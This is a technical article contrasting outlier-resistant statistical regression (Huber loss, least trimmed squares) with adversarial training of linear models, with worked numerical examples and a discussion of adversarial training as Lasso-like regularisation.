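# Adversarial training and outlier-resistant regression: what each protects against

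## Two meanings of robust regression

Linear regression predicts a number, the response y, from a vector x of one or more other measurements, the inputs. Each record in a data set holds one y and one x. The prediction is the weighted sum xᵀβ, where the weights β are the coefficients. A record's residual is its observed response minus its prediction, r = y − xᵀβ. Least squares, the usual way to fit the model, chooses the β that minimizes the sum of squared residuals.

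"Robust regression" refers to two families of methods for handling faulty data. The family from statistics limits or removes the effect of records with large residuals. The family from optimisation and machine learning, whose best-known member is adversarial training, fits the model to minimise its error under the worst small changes to the inputs. The shared name is unfortunate because the two families address faults that have little to do with each other.

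### One record against ninety-nine

Least squares minimizes the sum of squared residuals, so a residual ten times as large adds a hundred times as much to the sum. The fit can therefore lose accuracy on many records to slightly reduce one very large error. Suppose a clinic predicts weight from height for a hundred patients, using a line through the origin, and for simplicity every patient is 1.7 m tall and weighs 70 kg. The fitted slope is about 41 kg per metre. If a clerk then enters one weight as 7000 instead of 70.00, least squares predicts 139 kg for everybody. This is wrong by 69 kg for 99 patients, but the sum of squared residuals is 47.5 million, compared with 48.0 million at the correct slope. A larger typing error would raise the prediction further, without limit.

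Statisticians call such a record a response outlier because its y is far from the pattern while its x is ordinary. If the clerk had instead entered the height as 170 (centimetres) where the other records have 1.7, the record would be a leverage point, one whose x is so far from the others that it can pull the fit strongly. The slope would drop from 41 to 0.8 kg per metre, and the predicted weight of a normal patient would drop to 1.4 kg. The bad record's residual would be 68 kg in size, slightly less than the 69 kg of every sound record, so a search for the largest residuals would miss it.

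### Limiting the pull of a record

The statistical family changes what a residual costs. An M-estimator minimises a sum of some function ρ of the residuals:

min over β of Σᵢ ρ(yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ)

Least squares is the case ρ(r) = r²/2. The Huber loss, named after the statistician Peter Huber, is quadratic for residuals up to a threshold k and linear beyond it:

ρ(r) = r²/2 for |r| ≤ k, and k|r| − k²/2 for |r| > k

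The derivative of ρ, usually written ψ, determines how much each record influences the fit, because the terms ψ(rᵢ)xᵢ sum to zero at the minimum. Under least squares ψ(r) = r, which grows without limit, but the Huber loss caps its size at k. With k = 5 kg, the patient entered at 7000 kg has no more influence than a patient of the same height whose residual is 5 kg.

Least trimmed squares (LTS), which Peter Rousseeuw introduced in 1984, drops records altogether. The user chooses a number h smaller than the number of records n, and LTS minimises the sum of the h smallest squared residuals, which amounts to finding the h records that least squares fits best. The search is hard because the objective is far from convex. *Short course on robust statistics* (Loh, 2025) describes the theoretical properties of the optimum as largely unknown.

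The concern behind these estimators is older than the estimators. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, credit George Box with introducing the term "robustness" in 1953, for procedures that are insensitive to departures from ideal assumptions, and John Tukey with early work on how badly some conventional procedures react to minor ones. Huber's paper of 1964 made a theory of it, for a simpler problem than regression: estimating the centre of a distribution. Huber supposed that the observations are normal except for a fraction ε from an unknown source, and looked for the estimator with the smallest large-sample variance in the worst case. With symmetric contamination the answer is the Huber loss, and Loh derives the equation that ties k to ε:

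2φ(k)/k − 2Φ(−k) = ε/(1 − ε)

Here φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution function. For noise of unit variance, the equation gives k ≈ 1.95 when ε is 1% and k ≈ 1.14 when ε is 10%, so the loss becomes linear at a smaller residual when one suspects more contamination. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, called Huber's paper the founding paper of the "stability theory of statistical procedures".

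Frank Hampel's own thesis of 1968 supplied two measures of that stability. The influence function gives the effect on an estimator T of an infinitesimal amount of contamination at a point z, when the data otherwise follow a distribution F:

IF(z) = lim as t → 0 of [T((1 − t)F + t·(point mass at z)) − T(F)] / t

When this function is bounded, no single contamination can produce an arbitrarily large change, as *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference* (2026) explains. For the sample mean it is z minus the mean, which has no bound. For an M-estimator in regression, Loh splits it into two factors, one for the residual and one for the position of the record:

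IF(x₀, y₀) = [ψ(r₀) / E ψ′(r)] · [(E xxᵀ)⁻¹ x₀]

Capping ψ bounds only the left-hand factor. Huber's estimator therefore limits the influence of response outliers, but leverage points can still have unlimited influence through x₀. Later estimators also give less weight to records whose inputs are far from the rest of the data, which bounds the whole product.

Hampel's other measure, the breakdown point, is the smallest share of records that, if replaced, can move the estimate arbitrarily far. For the sample mean it is 1/n, since one record is enough. (Some authors, including Loh in the course notes, use the largest share that cannot do this, which makes it 0 for the mean.) For large samples the maximum is one half, roughly because beyond that the replaced records are the majority. The median reaches this maximum, and LTS nearly does when h is just over half of n. M-estimators do poorly on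 this measure once the inputs can contain gross errors, as Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014) emphasize in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*. Huber compared the two measures to the strength of a bridge, with the influence function describing the effect of a tiny disturbance and the breakdown point describing how large a disturbance the bridge can take before it collapses.

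The breakdown point is a crude measure, because an estimate can be useless long before its error becomes arbitrarily large. *The Threshold Breakdown Point* (2026) proposes refining it by measuring how much contamination is needed to move an M-estimator by a preset amount, though so far only for problems simpler than regression.

### Fitting to the worst small change

Adversarial training leaves the squared loss alone and changes the inputs. It fits β to minimise the loss after an imagined adversary has moved each input, within a set radius, in the direction that raises that record's loss most:

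min over β of Σᵢ max over ‖Δᵢ‖ ≤ δ of (yᵢ − (xᵢ + Δᵢ)ᵀβ)²

The perturbation radius δ is the largest change, in a chosen norm, that the adversary may make to one input vector x. Under the maximum norm, the adversary may shift every component of x by up to δ, while under the Euclidean norm, the squared shifts may sum to at most δ².

The damage the adversary can do depends on the coefficients through the dual norm ‖β‖*, which is the most that xᵀβ can change when x moves by one unit in the chosen norm. The dual of the maximum norm is the sum of absolute coefficients, and the Euclidean norm is its own dual. Suppose the coefficients are 3, −2 and 0.5 and the radius is 0.1. An adversary bound by the maximum norm can raise the first and third inputs by 0.1 and lower the second by 0.1, which moves the prediction by 0.1 × 5.5 = 0.55. Under the Euclidean norm, it can move the prediction by at most 0.1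 × 3.64, or about 0.36. The inner maximum therefore has the closed form (|rᵢ| + δ‖β‖*)², which *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) uses throughout its analysis.

This family comes from robust optimisation, the study of decisions that must hold up under the worst value of some uncertain quantity. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace it to a 1973 paper by Soyster that others neglected until the late 1990s. Robust optimisation was applied to regression in 1997, when El Ghaoui and Lebret, in *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, treated the data as unknown but bounded and minimised the worst-case residual. Chandrasekaran, Golub and colleagues solved a similar problem that year in *Worst-Case Parameter Estimation with Bounded Model Uncertainties*.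 They distinguished their method from "robust estimation", which they said puts no explicit bound on the size of the uncertainty.

In *Robust Regression and Lasso*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) then gave each input variable its own bound. Their adversary may add any vector of Euclidean length up to cⱼ to column j of the data matrix. They proved that the resulting problem is the same as minimising the length of the residual vector plus a penalty Σⱼ cⱼ|βⱼ|. With equal bounds and normalised columns, this is the Lasso, a widely used method that penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values and sets many coefficients to zero.

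Adversarial training in the present sense came from machine learning. Researchers had found that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an input could mislead an otherwise accurate image classifier, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015) proposed training on such altered inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues showed that the linear version fits the framework of Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, but the adversaries differ in how they can distribute changes across records. In the proof by Xu and colleagues, the worst change to each column is proportional to the vector of residuals, so the records that the model already fits badly receive the largest changes. In adversarial training, each record has its own limit, and the adversary changes every record by the full amount allowed.

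A search for "robust regression" returns work from both families, often with no indication of which is meant. Xu and colleagues use the heading "Robust Linear Regression" for their min-max problem, and the textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) uses the same name. Neither means Huber's estimator or LTS. Bertsimas and Copenhaver remark that the connection between robust optimisation and robust statistics is not clear, and they decline to propose one. Recent surveys, including the tutorial *Robust Processing and Learning* (2026), discuss the two together. There may be more than two meanings, since Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, also counts resistance to heavy-tailed data and the protection of privacy as forms of robustness.

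### Three questions about a corruption

Since the name does not settle which method to use, it helps to describe the fault itself. Three questions do most of the work.

Blanchet and colleagues distinguish corruption of the training data from corruption of later inputs by whether it occurs before or after the decision, when the analyst fixes β. Errors in collecting data come before the decision, as does poisoning, in which someone deliberately inserts or alters training records to distort the fitted model. A test-time attack comes after it, when someone makes a bounded change to an input of the finished model, chosen to raise its error. The formula for adversarial training can mislead here because it applies the changes Δᵢ to the training records. In the usual application, these changes only simulate attacks on future inputs, and the training data may be sound.

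Corruption can change a few records without limit or all records slightly. The standard model of the first kind is Huber's ε-contamination, in which a fraction ε of the training records comes from an arbitrary source. The data then follow (1 − ε)P + εH, where P is the distribution of interest and H can be anything. The source does not react to the sample, and it can add bad records but cannot remove sound ones. In the stronger, adaptive form of contamination, an adversary inspects the whole clean sample and then replaces up to εn records of its choice with arbitrary ones. *A modern take on Huber regression* (Loh, 2021) uses this form and lets the adversary alter both x and y. Such an adversary could remove the patients whose heights are most informative about the slope.

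At the other extreme, every record is slightly wrong, as with rounding or an imprecise instrument. Under ε-contamination, errors in 100% of records would make reliable estimation impossible, but here the size of each error is bounded. *The Trimmed Lasso* (2017) divides the two fields this way, assigning perturbations to robust optimisation and gross corruptions to robust statistics. The division is not perfectly clean, since Blanchet and colleagues mention statisticians who model small shifts of every sample by limiting the average distance the data may move.

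In a middle case, single cells of the data table are wrong instead of whole records. If each of 40 inputs independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, about a third of all records contain at least one error, although 99% of the cells are correct. *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference* treats both kinds of contamination in one model.

Robust regression can aim either to recover the true coefficients or to predict well under attack. A medical researcher who wants to know how strongly blood pressure affects a disease has the first goal, and cares about the distance between the estimate and the true β. Contamination limits how small that distance can be guaranteed to be. Loh proves this for the simplest case, estimating the mean of a normal distribution with unit variance. If two candidate means differ by ε, some distribution is an ε-contaminated version of both,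 so no amount of data is enough to tell them apart.

The operator of a model that faces attackers cares instead about the expected worst-case squared error within the radius, E max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ δ of (y − (x + Δ)ᵀβ)². The true coefficients need not minimise this quantity, because larger coefficients let the same perturbation change the prediction more. For example, in a model with a single input of mean zero, predicting with the true coefficient does worse under attack than ignoring the input once the attacker can move it by more than its standard deviation.

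## One wrong reading among five

Suppose an analyst has five records, each with one input x and one response y. The input is always 1, and the responses are 2, 2, 2, 2 and 12. The last response should also have been 2, but someone misread the instrument. The model is a line through the origin, so the analyst estimates only the slope β, and its correct value is 2. With one response outlier and one parameter, the example is simple enough that anyone can check the fits below by hand.

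The table lists the slopes from six methods, first with the wrong response set to 12 and then to 1002. The Huber threshold k is 1, LTS drops one record, and the adversary in adversarial training can move each input by up to δ = 0.1. For the models fitted with the response at 12, the last column gives the largest error on a correct record (x = 1, y = 2) if an attacker moves its input by up to 0.1 after fitting.

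| Method | Slope, wrong y = 12 | Slope, wrong y = 1002 | Worst error on an attacked sound record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Least squares | 4 | 202 | 2.4 |
| Huber | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0.475 |
| LTS | 2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Adversarial training, squared loss | 3.47 | 161.2 | 1.82 |
| Adversarial training, absolute loss | 2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Adversarial training, Huber loss | 2.004 | 2.004 | 0.205 |

Least squares returns the mean response, so its estimate rises from 4 to 202 as the error grows. Adversarial training in its usual form, with the squared loss, removes only about a quarter of the damage when the least squares estimate is 4 and about a fifth when it is 202. The other four methods stay at or near 2 however large the error is.

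### What the input adversary does to a bad record

The closed form of the adversary's problem takes only a few lines to derive. When the adversary changes x by Δ, the residual changes from r to r − Δᵀβ, where Δᵀβ can be anything from −δ‖β‖* to δ‖β‖*. The squared error is therefore largest at one end of the range, the end where the change adds to the residual instead of cancelling part of it. Under the maximum norm the worst change is Δⱼ = −δ·sign(r)·sign(βⱼ) for each input j, and under the Euclidean norm it is Δ = −δ·sign(r)·β/‖β‖₂. Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022), in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, describe the same proof in terms of Hölder's inequality, which bounds |Δᵀβ| by the product of the two norms, together with a Δ that attains the bound. Each record then contributes

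(|r| + δ‖β‖*)² = r² + 2δ‖β‖*|r| + δ²‖β‖*²

The r² is ordinary least squares. The term δ²‖β‖*² is the same for every record and penalises large coefficients. The middle term is a penalty that grows with the record's own residual, so a bad record pays more of it than a sound one. If we write the loss as half of this square, to match the Huber loss, its derivative with respect to the residual is

ψ(r) = r + δ‖β‖*·sign(r)

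The adversary adds a constant to the size of the least-squares ψ, whereas the Huber loss caps it. Under adversarial training, a record with a huge residual therefore keeps all the pull on the fit that it had under least squares.

In the five-record example we can follow the adversary's moves directly. For any slope between 2 and 12, the line passes above the four sound records, so the adversary raises their inputs to 1.1 and makes the predictions still higher. The line passes below the bad record, so its input goes down to 0.9. The best slope is the least-squares slope for these altered records, which is the sum of xy divided by the sum of x²:

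(4 × 1.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 12) / (4 × 1.1² + 0.9²) = 19.6 / 5.65 ≈ 3.47

If the bad response is 1002 instead of 12, the same formula gives a slope of 161.2. Each further unit of error raises the slope by 0.9/5.65, or about 0.16, compared with 0.2 for least squares.

This behaviour extends beyond adversarial training to a family of related methods. Wasserstein distributionally robust optimisation (Wasserstein DRO) minimises the worst expected loss over all distributions reachable from the data by moving probability mass a limited distance. There are several ways to measure the distance, indexed by an order p. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, study the squared loss when only the inputs may move. (Below p = 2 the worst case is infinite.) They prove that for every p from 2 upwards the worst-case loss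 is

sup over t of (1/n) Σᵢ (|rᵢ| + tᵢ‖β‖*)²

where the adversary chooses a separate radius tᵢ ≥ 0 for each record, and the p-th power mean of the radii may not exceed δ. As p goes to infinity every radius becomes δ, which is adversarial training.

At p = 2 the limit applies only to the root mean square of the radii, and the adversary does best by making each radius proportional to that record's residual. In this example the wrong reading has the largest residual, so its input moves most. At a slope of 4, the adversary would move it by 0.2 and the other four by 0.05 each. The fitted slope is 3.60 when the wrong reading is 12 and 161.8 when it is 1002, both slightly worse than under adversarial training.

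### Corrections in the analyst's favour

We can also write the classical methods as problems with an inner choice, but there the inner choice makes the loss smaller. Let the analyst change the response of any record by an amount γ before fitting, at a price of k per unit. The loss of a record becomes

min over γ of ½(r − γ)² + k|γ|

If |r| is at most k, any correction would add more penalty than it removes from the squared loss, so γ = 0 and the loss is r²/2. If |r| is larger, the best correction shrinks the residual to size k, leaving a loss of k²/2 and a penalty of k(|r| − k), which add up to k|r| − k²/2. Together, the two cases give the Huber loss. *Regularization of Case-Specific Parameters for Robustness and Efficiency* (2012) describes the step as winsorizing the residuals, which means pulling extreme ones back to a limit. *Outlier Detection Using Nonconvex Penalized Regression* (2010)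 proves that the equivalence also holds when the method estimates the noise level along with the coefficients.

In the example, Huber's slope of 2.25 leaves the bad record with a residual of 9.75. The best correction is 8.75, which turns the 12 into 3.25, and the mean of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 3.25 is 2.25. If the wrong response is 1002, the correction is 998.75 and the corrected response is again 3.25. The bad record still shifts Huber's slope by 0.25, but a larger error cannot shift it further.

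This works only if the penalty on corrections has the right form. *Robust Data Fusion via Subsampling* (2025) also works out what happens when the penalty is proportional to the square of the correction. Small corrections then add almost nothing to the loss and large ones add a lot, so the best choice is to correct every residual by the same proportion. The remaining loss is a constant times r², which gives the same fit as least squares. With a penalty proportional to |γ|, most records need no correction, and only the few with large residuals are corrected.

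LTS allows corrections of any size, without penalty, to a fixed number of records. Since such a correction can make a residual zero, it amounts to deleting the record. *The Trimmed Lasso* writes LTS as a minimisation over both the coefficients and the subset of records to keep, and calls this "min-min" robustness, in contrast with the "min-max" form of robust optimisation. *Optimistic Robust Optimization With Applications To Machine Learning* (2017) starts from robust optimisation and derives LTS as a special case of an optimistic version that ignores the largest errors.

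Suppose LTS may drop one of the five records. If it drops the 12, the other four lie exactly on a line of slope 2 and the sum of squares is zero. If it drops one of the sound records, the best slope is 4.5 and the sum of squares is 75. LTS minimizes the sum, so it drops the 12 and returns a slope of 2. Now suppose an adversary chooses which record to drop, and the analyst wants the slope with the smallest worst-case sum. The adversary would always remove the record that fits best, which is a sound one, so the answer would be 4.5. Although both problems use the same data and allow the same deletions, LTS gives the correct slope, while the adversarial version gives a worse slope than least squares.

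### Who moves last

Blanchet and colleagues explain why the optimistic version can be preferable, even though caution seems to favour the worst case. They treat their distinction between corruption before and after the decision as a difference in who moves first in a game between the statistician and nature. In distributionally robust optimisation, the statistician sees clean data and chooses the coefficients, and nature then chooses the conditions under which the model must work. Because nature can react to the coefficients, the statistician should choose those with the smallest worst-case loss, which is the min-max problem.

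In robust statistics, the data are contaminated first, and the statistician then chooses an estimator after seeing them. The model will have to work on the uncontaminated distribution, and the data still contain information about it. No further contamination follows, so a worst-case analysis of the observed data would guard against harm that won't occur. It is more sensible to look for a plausible correction of the data and fit the model to that. Blanchet and colleagues do this by minimising the expected loss over both the coefficients and a "rectification set" of distributions that the data might have had before contamination.

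The argument fits the example well, because one reading is already wrong and the useful question is which one. An adversary who moves inputs by 0.1 leaves the 12 in place and adds more error. If all five readings were correct and someone would later tamper with inputs, there would be nothing to correct and the worst-case calculation would be the relevant one.

But the order of moves motivates the min-min problem without proving that it works. When nature moves first, the game is a max-min problem, and replacing it with a double minimisation rests on a suggestion about what a reasonable statistician would do. Blanchet and colleagues support the min-min problem with one theorem, about estimating the mean of a distribution whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. The estimator's error has the best possible dependence on the contaminated share, the dimension and the sample size,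 provided the rectification set contains only distributions whose mean hardly moves when a small share of the probability is removed. They leave wider settings, such as small shifts of every record, to future research.

Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024), in *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*, call the optimistic reading "antithetical to a robust formulation" and object that its defenders justify it only indirectly, by showing that it reproduces estimators already known to be robust. They agree that worst-case methods tend to emphasise records with large losses, which is the opposite of what robust statistics recommends. They attribute this to the methods usually assuming nothing about the distribution of sound data, which leaves no way to distinguish an outlier from a rare but genuine observation.

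If a fifth of all future responses will be 12, a slope of 4 has a mean squared error of 16 and a slope of 2 has one of 20, so dropping the record, as LTS does, would be a mistake. The 12 counts as an error only if we assume something about sound data, for instance that they scatter narrowly around a line.

Chan and colleagues show that a worst-case method can use such a belief too. They construct the smallest set of distributions consistent with the data, given sampling error and a limited share of corrupted records, and then restrict it to a parametric family. For a family of log-concave distributions that differ only in location, the restricted set is never wider than a confidence interval based on Huber's 1964 estimator. The contrast between pessimism and optimism is therefore less fundamental than it looks, at least for estimating a location. This result does not help ordinary adversarial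 training, which makes no assumption of this kind.

Optimism is not enough either, because the analyst must also be optimistic about the right kind of fault. Suppose we keep the limit of 0.1 on each input but apply the most favourable change to each record instead of the worst. The loss of a record becomes the square of |r| − δ|β|, or zero if that difference is negative. The best slope for the five records is then 4.58, which is further from the true slope than the least-squares estimate. The slope rises because a small change in the input explains more of the gap to the 12 when the line is steeper.

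Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Outlier Rectification via Optimal Transport*, solve a similar problem through their choice of penalty for moving a data point. In their illustration, when the penalty is the squared distance, the best-case correction moves all the points towards each other, including the sound ones, and the fitted line is wrong. When the penalty is the square root of the distance, each further unit of movement adds less to the penalty than the one before, so the correction moves only the outliers, and moves them a long way. They tested the estimator on option prices by fitting surfaces of implied volatility, which were 30.4% smoother than those of baseline estimators and had a 6.3% lower average percentage error.

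### A large radius can look like resistance

The slope of 3.47 depends on the choice of radius, δ = 0.1. With the wrong response at 12, a larger radius helps. The slope under the squared loss falls as δ grows, reaches exactly 2 at a δ of about 0.48, and stays there until δ reaches 1. An analyst who tried δ = 0.5 on these data might conclude that adversarial training had detected the outlier.

The reason is a kink in the loss. At a slope of 2 the four sound records have residuals of zero, and the term 2δ‖β‖*|r| has a corner at r = 0. Any departure from 2 therefore costs something at once, whereas under least squares a small departure costs almost nothing. Let D be the error in the bad response, which is 10 when the response is 12. If we raise the slope slightly above 2, the total loss changes at the rate

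12δ + 20δ² − 2(1 − δ)D

As long as this is positive, the slope stays at 2. (Lowering the slope below 2 raises the loss for every δ below 1.) The first two terms do not depend on D, and their sum is at most 32 for δ up to 1. The last term comes from the bad record and grows in proportion to its error. The kink therefore keeps the slope at 2 only while D is at most (6δ + 10δ²)/(1 − δ). This limit is 0.78 for δ = 0.1, 11 for δ = 0.5 and 135 for δ = 0.9. With the response at 1002, D is 1000, and δ must be at least 0.98 to keep the slope at 2.

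So for any fixed radius below 1, a large enough error shifts the slope, which from there on rises in proportion to the error. At δ = 1 the model becomes useless for another reason, because the adversary can erase an input by moving it from 1 to 0. All slopes from 0 to 2 have the same worst-case loss at this radius, and for any larger radius the best slope is 0. Ribeiro and colleagues show that, in general, the zero solution minimises the adversarial loss exactly when δ is at least ‖Xᵀy‖/‖y‖₁, where X is the matrix of inputs and the numerator uses the adversary's norm. For the five records this ratio is 20/20 = 1, and it is still 1 when the wrong response is 1002.

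Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate the kink with a single record, y = 1 and an input vector of length 1. Along the direction of the input, |y − xᵀβ| + δ‖β‖₂ consists of three straight pieces, with corners at zero and at the exact fit. The minimum is at the exact fit when the radius δ is below 1 and at zero when δ is above 1. The corner favours an exact fit whether or not the record is correct. They also prove that when a model has more coefficients than records and the inputs are linearly independent across records, adversarial training below a certain radius fits all the training records exactly, including any wrong ones. In the five-record example, the kink favours the right answer only because the four sound records agree with each other and no other record agrees with the bad one.

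### Changing the loss

The squared loss is not essential to adversarial training. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that for any convex, non-decreasing function ℓ of the absolute residual, the worst input change within the radius gives

max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ δ of ℓ(|y − (x + Δ)ᵀβ|) = ℓ(|r| + δ‖β‖*)

The squared loss is the case ℓ(z) = z². (Their theorem also requires ℓ to be lower semicontinuous, a mild condition that the usual losses satisfy.) With the absolute loss, ℓ(z) = z, the total over n records is

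Σᵢ |rᵢ| + nδ‖β‖*

The penalty no longer depends on the residuals. In the example, raising the slope slightly above 2 adds 4 per unit for the sound records, subtracts 1 for the bad one and adds 0.5 for the penalty, a net increase of 3.5. Lowering it adds 5 per unit for the residuals and subtracts 0.5 for the penalty, a net increase of 4.5. The best slope is therefore 2, regardless of the size of the error. The Huber loss with k = 1 similarly gives 2.004, because the pull of the bad record is at most k.

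The three adversarial rows of the table use the same adversary and radius and differ only in the loss. When the wrong response is 1002, the slope is 161.2 with one loss and about 2 with the other two. Resistance to response outliers therefore comes from the loss function. The input adversary contributes none of it, and the resistance the kink adds at larger radii disappears as the error grows. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), a textbook, shows the same contrast without an adversary. In its example, a few outliers pull the squared-loss line towards them, while the absolute-loss and Huber-loss lines are almost identical and barely affected. But both of these losses are vulnerable to leverage points.

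*Concave Certificates* (2026) gives a bound that explains why the Huber loss also limits the adversary. If the adversary can shift a record's residual r by t, the Huber loss of that record rises by at most kt, however large r already is. If the loss is half the squared residual, it can rise by t|r| + t²/2. With a slope of 2 and a radius of 0.1, the adversary can shift the residual by 0.2. For the response of 1002, that shift can add 0.2 to the Huber loss and about 200 to half the squared residual.

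The combination of a worst-case problem with the absolute loss has led to some confusion about which part does the work. Chen and Paschalidis (2017), in *A Robust Learning Algorithm for Regression Models Using Distributionally Robust Optimization*, propose it as a defence against outliers. They minimise the worst expected absolute residual over a Wasserstein ball of order 1 and radius ε, which leads to

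(1/n) Σᵢ |rᵢ| + ε‖(−β, 1)‖*

The extra 1 appears because their adversary can change the responses as well as the inputs. If the adversary can change only the inputs, the penalty is on β alone and the problem is the same as adversarial training with the absolute loss.

Chen and Paschalidis argue that a well-chosen ball contains the true distribution and excludes the distribution of the outliers. But the ball is centred on the observed data, including the outliers, so the worst-case loss within it is always at least as large as the loss on that data. Hedging over the ball therefore cannot reduce the weight of a wrong reading. Chen and Paschalidis also say they chose the absolute loss because it reacts less to large residuals. In the five-record example, the protection against the wrong reading seems to come from that choice.

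Their simulations are consistent with that but do not settle it. They drew 100 training records with 20 inputs and an average of 30% outliers, shifted in both x and y, and tested the fitted models on clean data. Over ten data sets, their method with the Euclidean norm did better than the squared-loss methods, including ridge regression and the Lasso. But the other methods with an absolute loss and a penalty usually set all the coefficients to zero, because the penalty outweighed the loss. Something similar happens to the five records at a radius above 1. An analyst who replaces the squared loss still has to choose the radius carefully, because the absolute loss is small compared with the penalty when residuals are moderate.

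The last column of the table shows the threat for which adversarial training was designed. For a slope β between 2 and 12, the worst error on the sound record is (β − 2) + 0.1β. This error is 0.2 for LTS, 0.475 for Huber's method and 1.82 for adversarial training with the squared loss, about nine times the error of LTS, which takes no account of attacks. The outlier accounts for 1.47 of the 1.82 by displacing the line, and the attack itself adds only 0.35. The example favours LTS in one respect, because its sound records contain no noise. The true slope is therefore also the best slope under attack, and training against input attacks cannot improve on it.

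## Clean medical and wheat data: adversarial training as regularisation

When the data are noisy and have many inputs, unlike in the five-record example, training against input changes can help even if nobody attacks the model. Ribeiro and colleagues study this on two data sets that they leave uncorrupted, the records of 442 diabetes patients and the genotypes of 504 lines of wheat. Adversarial training acts there as regularisation, which adds a penalty for large coefficients to the fitting problem.

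### Penalties on the coefficients

Least squares uses every input in the model, including inputs that match the response only by chance in the training records. The more inputs there are, the more chance patterns the fit absorbs, and the worse it predicts new records. This is overfitting. A penalty counters it by making a coefficient grow only if it reduces the error enough to pay for itself. Three common methods minimise the following sums:

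- Lasso: (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ² + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|
- Ridge regression: (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ² + λ Σⱼ βⱼ²
- Square-root Lasso: √((1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ²) + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|

λ sets the strength of the penalty. The Lasso also selects variables by setting some coefficients to zero, whereas ridge regression shrinks all coefficients and usually leaves none at zero. The square-root Lasso takes the root of the mean squared error, which makes λ easier to choose.

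The diabetes data have ten inputs: age, sex, body mass index, average blood pressure and six blood serum measurements. The response measures how far the disease has progressed. Ribeiro and colleagues fitted the Lasso for many values of λ, and adversarial training under the maximum norm for many values of the radius δ. They plotted each method's coefficients against the sum of their absolute values. The two sets of curves are almost indistinguishable, and both methods set coefficients to zero. Adversarial training under the Euclidean norm resembles ridge regression, except that a large enough radius makes all its coefficients exactly zero.

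The expanded form of the adversarial loss shows where the resemblance comes from. Averaged over n records, it adds two terms to the mean squared error:

2δ‖β‖* · (1/n) Σᵢ |rᵢ| + δ²‖β‖*²

Under the maximum norm, ‖β‖* is the Lasso's sum of absolute coefficients, ‖β‖₁. If the mean absolute residual stayed the same as β changed, the first term would be a Lasso penalty with λ equal to 2δ times that mean. Ribeiro and colleagues show that it does stay the same if every response is positive, every input averages zero, and the coefficients are small enough that no prediction exceeds its response in size. No residual is then negative and the predictions average zero, so the mean absolute residual equals the mean response ȳ for all such β. Each adversarial solution β̂ is then also a Lasso solution, with λ = 2δ(ȳ + δ‖β̂‖₁). Because this λ depends on β̂, an analyst can compute it only after fitting.

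The diabetes data meet these conditions along only part of the path, but the curves stay close beyond it. Ribeiro and colleagues explain this with a large-sample argument. When the inputs are distributed symmetrically around zero, the signs of the residuals are nearly uncorrelated with the inputs, and the two problems have approximately the same solution. The solutions could differ if the inputs are strongly skewed.

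### Rows, columns and the shape of the penalty

The match is only approximate because the two methods correspond to different adversaries. Adversarial training limits the change to each record, which is a row of the input table, whereas Xu, Caramanis and Mannor limited the change to each variable, which is a column. Their limit gives the square-root Lasso exactly. (The ordinary Lasso traces out the same set of solutions, at different values of λ.)

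An example with two records shows the difference. Suppose the absolute coefficients sum to 1. A column adversary may add changes of total length 1 to each column, and a row adversary may change each entry by up to 0.707, so its changes to a column also have length at most 1. If the residuals are 3 and 3, either adversary can lengthen the residual vector from 4.24 to 5.24. If they are 0 and 5, the column adversary can put all its changes into the badly fitted record and lengthen the vector from 5 to 6. The row adversary can change each residual by at most 0.707, so it reaches only 5.75. The increase it causes therefore depends on how the errors are spread over the records, and no penalty on β alone can reproduce that.

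Bertsimas and Copenhaver work out in general when fitting against a worst case is equivalent to adding a penalty. Suppose a norm g measures the residual vector r, and the adversary may choose any matrix of changes Δ for which g(Δβ) is at most λh(β) for every β, where h is another norm. Then the worst-case loss is exactly g(r) + λh(β). By the triangle inequality, the loss cannot be larger, and the adversary reaches this value by choosing Δ so that Δβ points in the same direction as r. For other sets of changes, equality fails when the adversary cannot produce that alignment. The table gives the relevant cases for n records.

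| Measure of the residuals | Limit on the adversary | Added to the loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Euclidean length | Each column, length at most λ | λ‖β‖₁ |
| Euclidean length | Whole table, root of the sum of squared changes at most λ | λ‖β‖₂ |
| Sum of absolute values | Each row, norm at most λ | nλ‖β‖* |
| Largest absolute value | Each row, norm at most λ | λ‖β‖* |
| Euclidean length | Each row, norm at most λ | Between λ‖β‖* and √n·λ‖β‖*, depending on the residuals |

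The last line is adversarial training with the squared loss, because the β that minimises the worst-case length also minimises the worst-case sum of squares. For the 442 diabetes patients √n is 21, so the bounds are far apart. Bertsimas and Copenhaver also show that when the equivalence fails, the two families of solutions may not overlap at all, whatever the radius and penalty. They prove this with constructed examples, so the solutions could still match closely on a particular data set such as the diabetes records.

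### Exact fits below a threshold

The difference becomes plain when a model has more inputs than records. Infinitely many coefficient vectors then usually fit the training data exactly. The one with the smallest ‖β‖* is the minimum-norm interpolator. The Lasso and ridge regression approach such an exact fit only as λ shrinks to zero. Adversarial training reaches it at a positive radius, because of the kink in its loss. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that, when the records' input vectors are linearly independent, the minimum-norm interpolator solves the adversarial problem if and only if δ is at most

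δ̄ = 1 / (n · maxᵢ |α̂ᵢ|)

Here α̂ is the vector that maximises αᵀy subject to ‖Xᵀα‖ ≤ 1, where X is the matrix of inputs and ‖·‖ is the norm used to measure the adversary's perturbations.

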